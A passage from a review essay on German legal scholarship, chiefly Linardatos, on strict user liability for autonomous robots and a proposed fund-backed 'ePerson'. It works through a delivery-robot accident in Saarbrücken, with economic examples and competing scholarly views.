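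For Linardatos, the decisive reason for strict user liability is again how much a firm uses its machines, which he calls the activity level. A delivery company might send each of its robots on 20,000 trips a year, while a bakery sends its only robot, of the same model, on 1,000. If each trip causes an average of 10 cents of harm to other people, a delivery robot causes €2,000 of harm a year and the bakery's robot €100. If the manufacturer pays for all this harm and sells equal numbers to both kinds of buyer, it must add €1,050 a year to the price of every robot. The bakery then pays €950 too much and the delivery company €950 too little for each robot, which Linardatos calls cross-subsidy. Neither buyer pays anything extra for an additional trip, so, like a cleaning firm that is liable only for fault, neither has a reason to forgo trips that cost other people more than they save the buyer.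 Strict user liability would give both buyers that reason.

Mayrhofer takes the cross-subsidy seriously but thinks markets can correct it. Manufacturers could sell robots together with insurance whose premium rises with use, or charge per trip. Autonomous vehicles in particular may end up in large providers' fleets, with customers paying per ride. Linardatos devotes a chapter section to how the sharing economy changes who counts as a keeper and how liability steers behaviour. If the delivery company rented its robots by the trip, the manufacturer could include the 10 cents in each fee, and the argument for user liability would be much weaker, but it remains strong where buyers pay once and use the machine as often as they like.

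### The catch-all rule and its conditions

Linardatos recommends that the legislature enact a catch-all rule (*Auffangtatbestand*) of strict liability for users. The rule would be subsidiary, applying only where no special statute already governs the field, because he wants to preserve the choices legislators have made in those statutes and the practice courts have built on them. It would mainly serve new technologies, such as nanotechnology and molecular robots.

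In March 2021, the strict liability of vehicle keepers under road traffic law did not extend to vehicles that can't exceed 20 kilometres an hour, so the woman could not rely on it. Whether the catch-all rule would have helped her depends on the reason for that exemption. If the legislature decided that slow vehicles do not deserve strict liability, respect for that choice is a reason not to apply the rule. If the drafters were only thinking of slow vehicles with human drivers, there is a gap to fill. In July 2021, the legislature settled part of this question by removing the exemption for vehicles with an autonomous driving function, as the statute defines it, while they drive autonomously. A delivery robot that meets the definition now falls under the special statute, which makes the catch-all rule unnecessary, but no such statute covers a cleaning robot in a department store.

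Linardatos derives the conditions of the rule from values he finds in existing strict liability statutes. The activity must carry a specific risk that exists generally, not only because of the circumstances of one case. He also considers how many people the risk can affect and how severely, whether they can avoid it or must accept it as part of social life, and whether it persists. The user must have opened up the source of danger, must control both it and the activity, and must be a suitable person to hold liable.

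The delivery robots probably satisfy these conditions. Pedestrians have not agreed to share the pavement with them and cannot easily avoid them, and the company decides where and how often they run. It is less clear that the risk is severe enough, because a light robot at walking pace rarely injures anyone as badly as this one injured the woman's hip. A robot lawnmower in a fenced garden would not meet the conditions, because strangers can stay out of the garden.

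These conditions partly answer Mayrhofer's objection to strict liability for autonomous machines in general. She accepts that such machines create a danger nobody can fully control. But in her view they do not, on the whole, cause more frequent or greater harm than people or ordinary machines, and lack of control alone does not justify strict liability. Linardatos's rule also requires more than autonomy, since it depends on the reach and severity of the particular risk. This flexibility creates uncertainty. A company may learn only from a court whether its machines are dangerous enough for strict liability, long after it has had to decide on insurance.

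It can also be unclear who the user is. The European Parliament's draft of October 2020, which Linardatos discusses, distinguished between a "frontend operator", who primarily decides on the system's use, and a "backend operator", who provides data and technical support. The delivery company is clearly the frontend operator. But if the software firm steers the fleet remotely and can stop any robot at any moment, it may be better able to control the danger. The activity argument still supports suing the delivery company, which orders the trips.

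### A rule without a new statute?

Until the legislature acts, courts could try to derive strict liability for users from existing law by induction. A court would compare several statutes, extract the principle they share and apply it to a case none of them covers. The traditional obstacle is the enumeration principle, under which strict liability exists only where a statute provides for it. In 1971, the Federal Court of Justice refused to extend strict liability to a burst water main and left the matter to the legislature, which later extended it to water pipes.

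Linardatos calls this principle "supposed" and examines its background in nineteenth-century economic liberalism. He also calls "supposed" the premise that strict liability presupposes insurable risks. But he discusses limits to induction as well, and he directs his main proposal to the legislature. A judge-made rule would apply to the delivery company only after the accident, when the company can no longer buy insurance or reduce its trips, so the rule could not have influenced the activity that caused this injury. Mayrhofer defends the enumeration principle in her chapter on animals.

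### Wagner's objection

Wagner makes the most important argument against strict user liability in a post on Oxford Law Blogs. He directed it at a 2017 European Parliament resolution, before Linardatos published his book. In Wagner's view, the manufacturer of an autonomous machine can prevent accidents most cheaply, and may be the only one able to prevent them, because its software determines how the whole fleet behaves. Strict user liability would move the cost of accidents away from the party that controls safety. Users could sue the manufacturer to recover what they had paid, but that would waste money on a second round of claims. He thinks liability for fault is enough to stop users from tampering with or misusing their machines.

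Suppose a better camera would cost €300 per robot and halve the harm. If only users are liable, the delivery company would pay for the camera because it would save €1,000 a year on each robot. The bakery would not, because it would save only €50 a year, or €250 over five years. Both buyers also have to believe the manufacturer's claims about the camera. User liability therefore puts some pressure on the manufacturer to make safer robots, but less than direct liability would.

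Subsidiarity does little to answer this objection. The catch-all rule gives way to special statutes, so Wagner's problem can arise in fewer fields. But in those fields, the victim can still claim against the user without first pursuing the manufacturer.

Other parts of Linardatos's position answer Wagner better. Linardatos would keep manufacturer liability, so a manufacturer whose robot is defective remains liable alongside the user. If the robot has no defect, the manufacturer pays nothing under present law, so making the user pay relieves the victim rather than the manufacturer. But Mayrhofer reports that Wagner has since proposed making manufacturers strictly liable whenever a "digital danger" materialises, which would make them pay for accidents without a defect as well. The disagreement is then about whether it matters more to make robots safer or to limit the number of trips. Wagner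 has the better case for a closed product that one firm designs and updates, while Linardatos has the better case where use varies greatly between buyers and nobody charges by the trip.

Wagner's objection assumes that manufacturers sell hardware and software as a closed bundle. He makes an exception for machines that users can assemble from separate products, because he considers it unacceptable to make the victim find out which component caused the accident. The robot in Saarbrücken falls under this exception.

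Mayrhofer suggests making the user a kind of guarantor for such victims' claims against the manufacturer, without leaving the user to bear the final loss. The woman could collect from the delivery company, which would then have to recover the money from the manufacturer. This also gives the company some reason to limit its trips, because it will not always get its money back. But a guarantor owes only what the manufacturer owes. If the robot had no defect, the woman would receive nothing unless the law also made manufacturers liable for harm caused by products without defects, which Mayrhofer supports only for products that pose a special danger.

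## Whether an AI system should be a legal person

Under all the rules discussed so far, the pedestrian in Saarbrücken would have to claim compensation from an existing person. Linardatos also considers creating a new legal person, which he calls an ePerson and, in some contexts, a "synthetic organisation" or an "artificial entity". The ePerson would be listed on a public register and own a fund that the firms behind the delivery robots pay into, and the pedestrian would claim against it. Linardatos defines it as a subject without people in it that serves the purposes of liability and company law, with no claim to moral status.

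Before Linardatos wrote, the European Parliament had proposed in 2017 that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots be given the status of electronic persons. According to Hawighorst (2026), in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, the proposal brought wider attention to a view that only a few scholars held. Opponents collected signatures for an open letter against any legal status for robots, and in 2020 the German private-law scholar Thomas Riehm published an emphatic plea against the electronic person. Linardatos cites both the letter and Riehm's plea when he asks whether the law should strictly prevent such a person.

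### From Savigny to the machine

Linardatos first argues that even human beings have legal capacity only because the law ascribes it to them, and that nineteenth-century jurists left room for non-human legal subjects. He concludes that the case for a new legal person depends on the purpose it would serve.

History supports the claim about ascription. Forster and Rieder note that Roman law classified slaves as things, so being human did not always bring legal capacity. But a legislature is less free to deny legal capacity to people than to machines. Linardatos quotes the legislative materials of the BGB, which describe recognising every human being's legal capacity as a command of reason and ethics. A parliament would wrong people by withdrawing their legal capacity, whereas refusing it to a robot would at worst be an inconvenient rule. So the claim shows that legislators may add legal persons,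 but not that machines have the same standing as people. Linardatos doesn't need to show that they do, because he wants only a functional status for them.

The claim about the older jurists depends on how one reads Savigny. On Linardatos's reading, Savigny knew that associations existed in the real world and needed the state only to make them legal subjects. Applied to machines, this would mean that only the state can make one a legal person. Forster and Rieder think instead that Savigny tied legal personality to free will, which a robot lacks because its power to decide rests on human programming. Linardatos has the stronger argument on one point, since a company has no free will of its own either, although Savigny's associations consisted of people who did.

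Otto von Gierke, Savigny's successor in this debate, regarded associations as real persons but still thought that the law alone decides what counts as a legal subject. Savigny required a grant by the state, but Gierke accepted a customary rule as enough. Gierke could imagine a legal order that gave personality to gods, animals, plots of land or documents, though he despised the idea. He thought that treating something that never had a will as a person was legal thinking "completely detached from the ground of reality". Linardatos asks whether that criticism still holds after more than 130 years. He concedes that sources almost two centuries old don't cover machines, and he concludes from Savigny and Gierke only that legal theory poses no absolute obstacle to making an AI system a legal person.

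The foundation may be a better precedent. German law treats it as a legal person even though it has only assets and a purpose, with no members. Linardatos examines whether a legal person needs people in it, and looks at foundation boards when he asks whether it needs human managers. Forster and Rieder add that the Federal Constitutional Court grants foundations fundamental rights. They conclude that the German constitution would permit an ePerson, although they would prefer to keep the distinction between people and machines.

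Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin, in *Philosophical Reflections on AI Responsibility*, reject the ePerson because responsibility requires a degree of reason, freedom and autonomy that AI systems will not have in the foreseeable future. This is a good objection to blaming a machine, but it does not rule out treating a machine's fund as a debtor, since a debtor needs money rather than reason. Forster and Rieder tell of landowners in ancient Asia Minor who sued a river for flooding their fields. The river lost, and its fine was paid from ferry fares, so the people who profited from the crossing paid for the flood damage. But a legislature could have ordered them to pay without a lawsuit against the river, which is a difficulty for Linardatos.

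### What a single debtor saves

Suppose the woman's damages for her broken hip come to €60,000, covering treatment, lost earnings and pain. Under joint and several liability, each liable firm owes her the whole sum, and the firm that pays can recover shares from the others. She must first prove that at least one of them is liable. She sues the software firm and wins, after the two sides have spent €20,000 on lawyers and experts. The software firm then sues the hardware firm and the map firm for their shares, and each dispute costs another €10,000. In total, the parties have spent €40,000 on litigation over €60,000 in damages. If the court had found neither a defect nor carelessness in the first case, the woman would have received nothing, and the two sides would still have spent €20,000.

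Now suppose an ePerson must pay whenever one of its robots injures someone. The woman shows what she lost and that a robot with a certain register number hit her. The fund pays her €60,000, handling the claim costs €3,000, and the firms do not sue each other. The fund has to collect the expected cost of harm in advance. If each of the 200 robots makes 20,000 trips a year, at an expected 10 cents of harm per trip, that cost is €400,000. With €40,000 for administration, the firms must pay in €440,000 a year, or 11 cents per trip. If they agree to split this by percentage, the delivery company might pay 40 per cent (€176,000), the software firm 30 per cent (€132,000), the hardware firm 20 per cent (€88,000) and the map firm 10 per cent (€44,000).

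Linardatos supports the idea with the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 theory that firms exist because negotiating a separate contract for every piece of work costs money, so it is often cheaper to bring people together in one organisation. Linardatos presents the ePerson as a similar node among the participants. Four firms form six pairs, each of which may have to settle who owes what to whom, but they need only four links to a common fund. With 20 firms, there are 190 pairs and 20 links. The saving is modest for a small, stable group, because its members can fix their shares in advance through a sharing agreement, which Linardatos also discusses. The case for a common fund is stronger when there are more participants and they change more often.

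A fund can also weaken a firm's incentive to be careful. Suppose the map firm could prevent €100,000 of harm a year by updating its maps more often, at a cost of €30,000. With a fixed share of 10 per cent, it would save only €10,000 in contributions, so it would not make the extra updates. Under joint and several liability it would face the full €100,000, but only if somebody could prove each time that the map was to blame. Linardatos discusses this moral hazard. He wants to determine the contributions automatically, and he counts "individual" incentives among the reasons for an ePerson. If the robots' data showed that bad maps played a part in many accidents, and the fund therefore charged the map firm 40 per cent of the avoidable harm, the firm would save €40,000 in contributions by spending €30,000 on updates.

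The firms would then have a reason to argue about the data, which would bring back some of the disputes that the fund was meant to prevent. These disputes should be cheaper, though, because a formula for contributions can be roughly right over four million trips, while a court has to decide a single accident correctly. Where systems interact so closely that even the data don't show what caused the harm, contributions can only be divided by a rough formula.

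The woman benefits mostly from not having to prove a defect, and a legislature could give her that without creating a new legal person, by imposing the same rule on the delivery company and requiring it to insure. Linardatos's own catch-all rule of strict user liability would also give her a single defendant. The ePerson would add more if robots from five delivery companies, the city's traffic lights and a shared map service together caused an accident, because no one user would then be the obvious defendant. Mayrhofer bases her own study on the responsibility of individual people and organisations, but she allows that liability of collectives might even work better in an increasingly networked world.

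### No hiding behind the fund

Suppose the fund holds €2 million and a faulty update sends 30 robots into traffic, causing €5 million of harm. If the ePerson is the only debtor, the victims receive 40 cents per euro of loss. Wagner's main objection, in his post on Oxford Law Blogs, is that separate personality would protect manufacturers and users from liability for the shortfall, as a company protects its shareholders, and would remove their incentive to take care. He considers compulsory insurance more efficient than a fund, but insurance policies also have upper limits. In his view, a legislature that wants to cap these firms' liability should debate the cap openly instead of hiding it in the concept of an ePerson.

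Linardatos says the ePerson must not be used to shield individuals from liability. On that principle, the software firm that released the faulty update would still be liable for its own wrong, and the victims could claim the missing €3 million from it. This answers Wagner's objection but reduces the savings, because the firm would have to contribute to the fund and also insure itself against direct claims. Victims with very large losses would again have to find out who caused them, so the "one-stop shop" would work best for ordinary accidents.

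Linardatos and Wagner are closer than the objection suggests. Wagner also treats legal personality as a functional concept, and Linardatos cites him when defining the ePerson. Wagner accepts an ePerson for machines assembled from separate products, like the robot in Saarbrücken. Its insurers would bear the risk of failing to recover the money from whichever firm was responsible. But until it is common to sell the parts of such machines separately, Wagner wants legislators to concentrate on product liability.

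### How to create an ePerson

The law has two classic ways of creating a legal person. In a licensing system, an authority decides on each application, as German authorities do when they recognise a foundation. In a system of fixed statutory conditions, anyone who meets the conditions can demand registration, as the founders of a limited company can. Linardatos combines the two. This suits an unfamiliar technology because an authority can examine whether a proposed ePerson makes sense, while applicants know from the fixed conditions what they must provide, and those conditions limit the authority's discretion.

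For the delivery robots, the register might list the fleet under a number, and each robot would carry a mark that lets pedestrians identify it. The entry would state a seat and a purpose, such as delivering groceries in Saarbrücken, so that the fleet could not quietly move into another business. Human representatives and administrators would act for the ePerson and look after it. This partly answers the open letter, whose signatories objected that a robot, unlike a company, has no people behind it to represent and direct it. Linardatos also deals with the duty to file for insolvency, which only makes sense if some person has to watch the accounts.

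The money could come from insurance, capital or both, and Linardatos leaves the choice to the legislature. With €2 million of its own capital, the ePerson could pay small claims at once, but the firms would have to tie up the money before the first trip, and a single day's accidents could exhaust it. Insurance might cover €10 million for a yearly premium. But insurers fear accumulated losses, which Linardatos also considers, because one error in shared software can cause many accidents at once. He regards entry costs as indispensable in every case, as a threshold of seriousness, since without them anybody could register a thousand ePersons with no assets. These costs also make an ePerson a poor choice for the bakery with one robot and €100 of expected harm a year, unless it can join a larger pool.

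Forster and Rieder report two doubts about such schemes. A fund does not reliably protect victims against insolvency, and a register helps little if nobody can say where an AI system is located. The first doubt depends on how much money the law requires. The second is harder to resolve for software that runs in many copies at once than for a robot with a number on its side. Linardatos sets requirements for identification, and his technical conditions include robust software and the ability to receive updates. He also provides for dissolution and for changes to the registered features. If the delivery company replaced the navigation software, for instance, the authority might have to check whether the ePerson still met its conditions.

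Linardatos's draft statute begins with common rules for all artificial legal subjects and adds special rules for "synthetic organisations". It then offers one set of provisions for an insurance-based fund and another for a capital-based fund, followed by rules for court proceedings. He puts his proposals on attributing the behaviour of autonomous systems in a separate part, so a legislature could adopt those proposals without introducing the ePerson.

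An ordinary limited company could do some of this today. The four firms could found one, transfer the robots to it and make it liable for accidents. But German law requires only €25,000 of share capital for such a company, less than half of what the woman is owed, and she could not normally claim against its shareholders. Forster and Rieder discuss Wendehorst's proposal for a special "E-GmbH", a limited company with a liability fund, and consider it an artificial detour that adds company-law problems. Linardatos's design also borrows heavily from company law, so it cannot avoid all of these problems, though it ties the legal status to the fund from the start.

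### Organisations on a blockchain

Linardatos sees a second use for artificial persons in organisations that run on a blockchain, a digital record shared across many computers. In a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, people typically buy tokens and use them to vote, and program code carries out the result. If 4,000 strangers put €8 million into a DAO that lends money and it fails to pay a supplier, the supplier cannot easily tell whom to sue.

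Many lawyers would look to partnership law, under which people who agree to pursue a common purpose can become personally liable for the partnership's debts. Linardatos objects that the agreement and the common purpose would often be fictions among token holders who have never dealt with one another. He also finds tensions with principles of German partnership law, such as the rules that partners must run the partnership themselves and that outsiders must not control it. He sees more merit in treating token holders like co-owners of a thing, but finds weaknesses in that approach too.

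For decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), Linardatos proposes a special legal subject licensed by the state, though he excludes some structures from it. He also compares foreign law, including Malta's act on "innovative technology arrangements". Legal personality is a smaller step for a DAO than for a robot, because a DAO already has a pool of money and people who contributed it, which makes it much more like a company.

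### Is it necessary?

Linardatos's proposal differs from Teubner's, which would give each system a limited legal status suited to its role. A program that concludes contracts, for example, could have just enough legal capacity to act as an agent for somebody else. As Forster and Rieder explain, Teubner requires that the system act purposefully, communicate and decide under uncertainty. It meets the last requirement if its developer can neither reconstruct its choice nor predict the next one. While Teubner starts from what the system can do in society, Linardatos starts from what the law would gain from a separate debtor. On his reasoning, even a very capable system may not need to be a person if its operator clearly has to pay. In their later book, Beckers and Teubner apply principal-agent liability to the acts of autonomous software and network liability to close interaction between people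 and AI.

Auer wrote her critique of Teubner two years before Linardatos's book appeared, and only part of it applies to him. She denies that something must be a legal person because it communicates as a social system, since ecosystems would then qualify too. She would rather give legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats. Linardatos also draws on sociology to explain how legal persons arise, but his case for the ePerson does not rest on communication. Auer also doubts that a program would respond to the threat of losing its own capital, and thinks it more efficient to program it correctly in the first place. She is right about the program, but contributions to a fund are meant to influence the firms that build and use it.

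Another of her arguments does apply to Linardatos. She writes that the law often needs to hold a collective responsible, but that this need does not create a new legal status. Her example is product liability, which applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form. The law can also make the delivery company, the software firm or an insurer liable, and for most accidents that is simpler than creating a legal person. But her example assumes that there is a manufacturer or some other suitable party to hold liable. If dozens of firms contribute to a network and none of them controls it, any choice among them will look arbitrary, and a common fund becomes more attractive. Even then, the fund could belong to an association of the firms or to a public body.

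More recent books also doubt that AI systems need legal personality. In *Der elektronische Agent*, Lehrhuber (2025) calls the current models of AI systems as legal subjects "neither necessary nor appropriate", which is almost exactly Auer's verdict. In his summary, he rejects these models as a group without naming who proposed them. Hawighorst is more open to the idea. She agrees with Linardatos that the legislature creates legal personality, within constitutional limits, and she too considers a register, human representation and liability assets. She thinks personhood for AI is feasible and could clarify some questions of contract and liability law, but that it is not currently necessary and would take considerable legislative effort. In her introduction, she lists Teubner and several other early supporters of a legal status for AI, but not Linardatos, whose book came later than the works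 she cites there.

Hawighorst leaves the decision to politics, and Linardatos likewise describes a new legal subject in contract law as an economic or political choice. He says he is writing partly for a future that is only dimly visible, so the finding that an ePerson is not yet needed does not refute him. But it does mean he has to show which accidents or contracts the simpler rules, including his own, will fail to handle. His April 2023 publication list contains no later title devoted to the ePerson.
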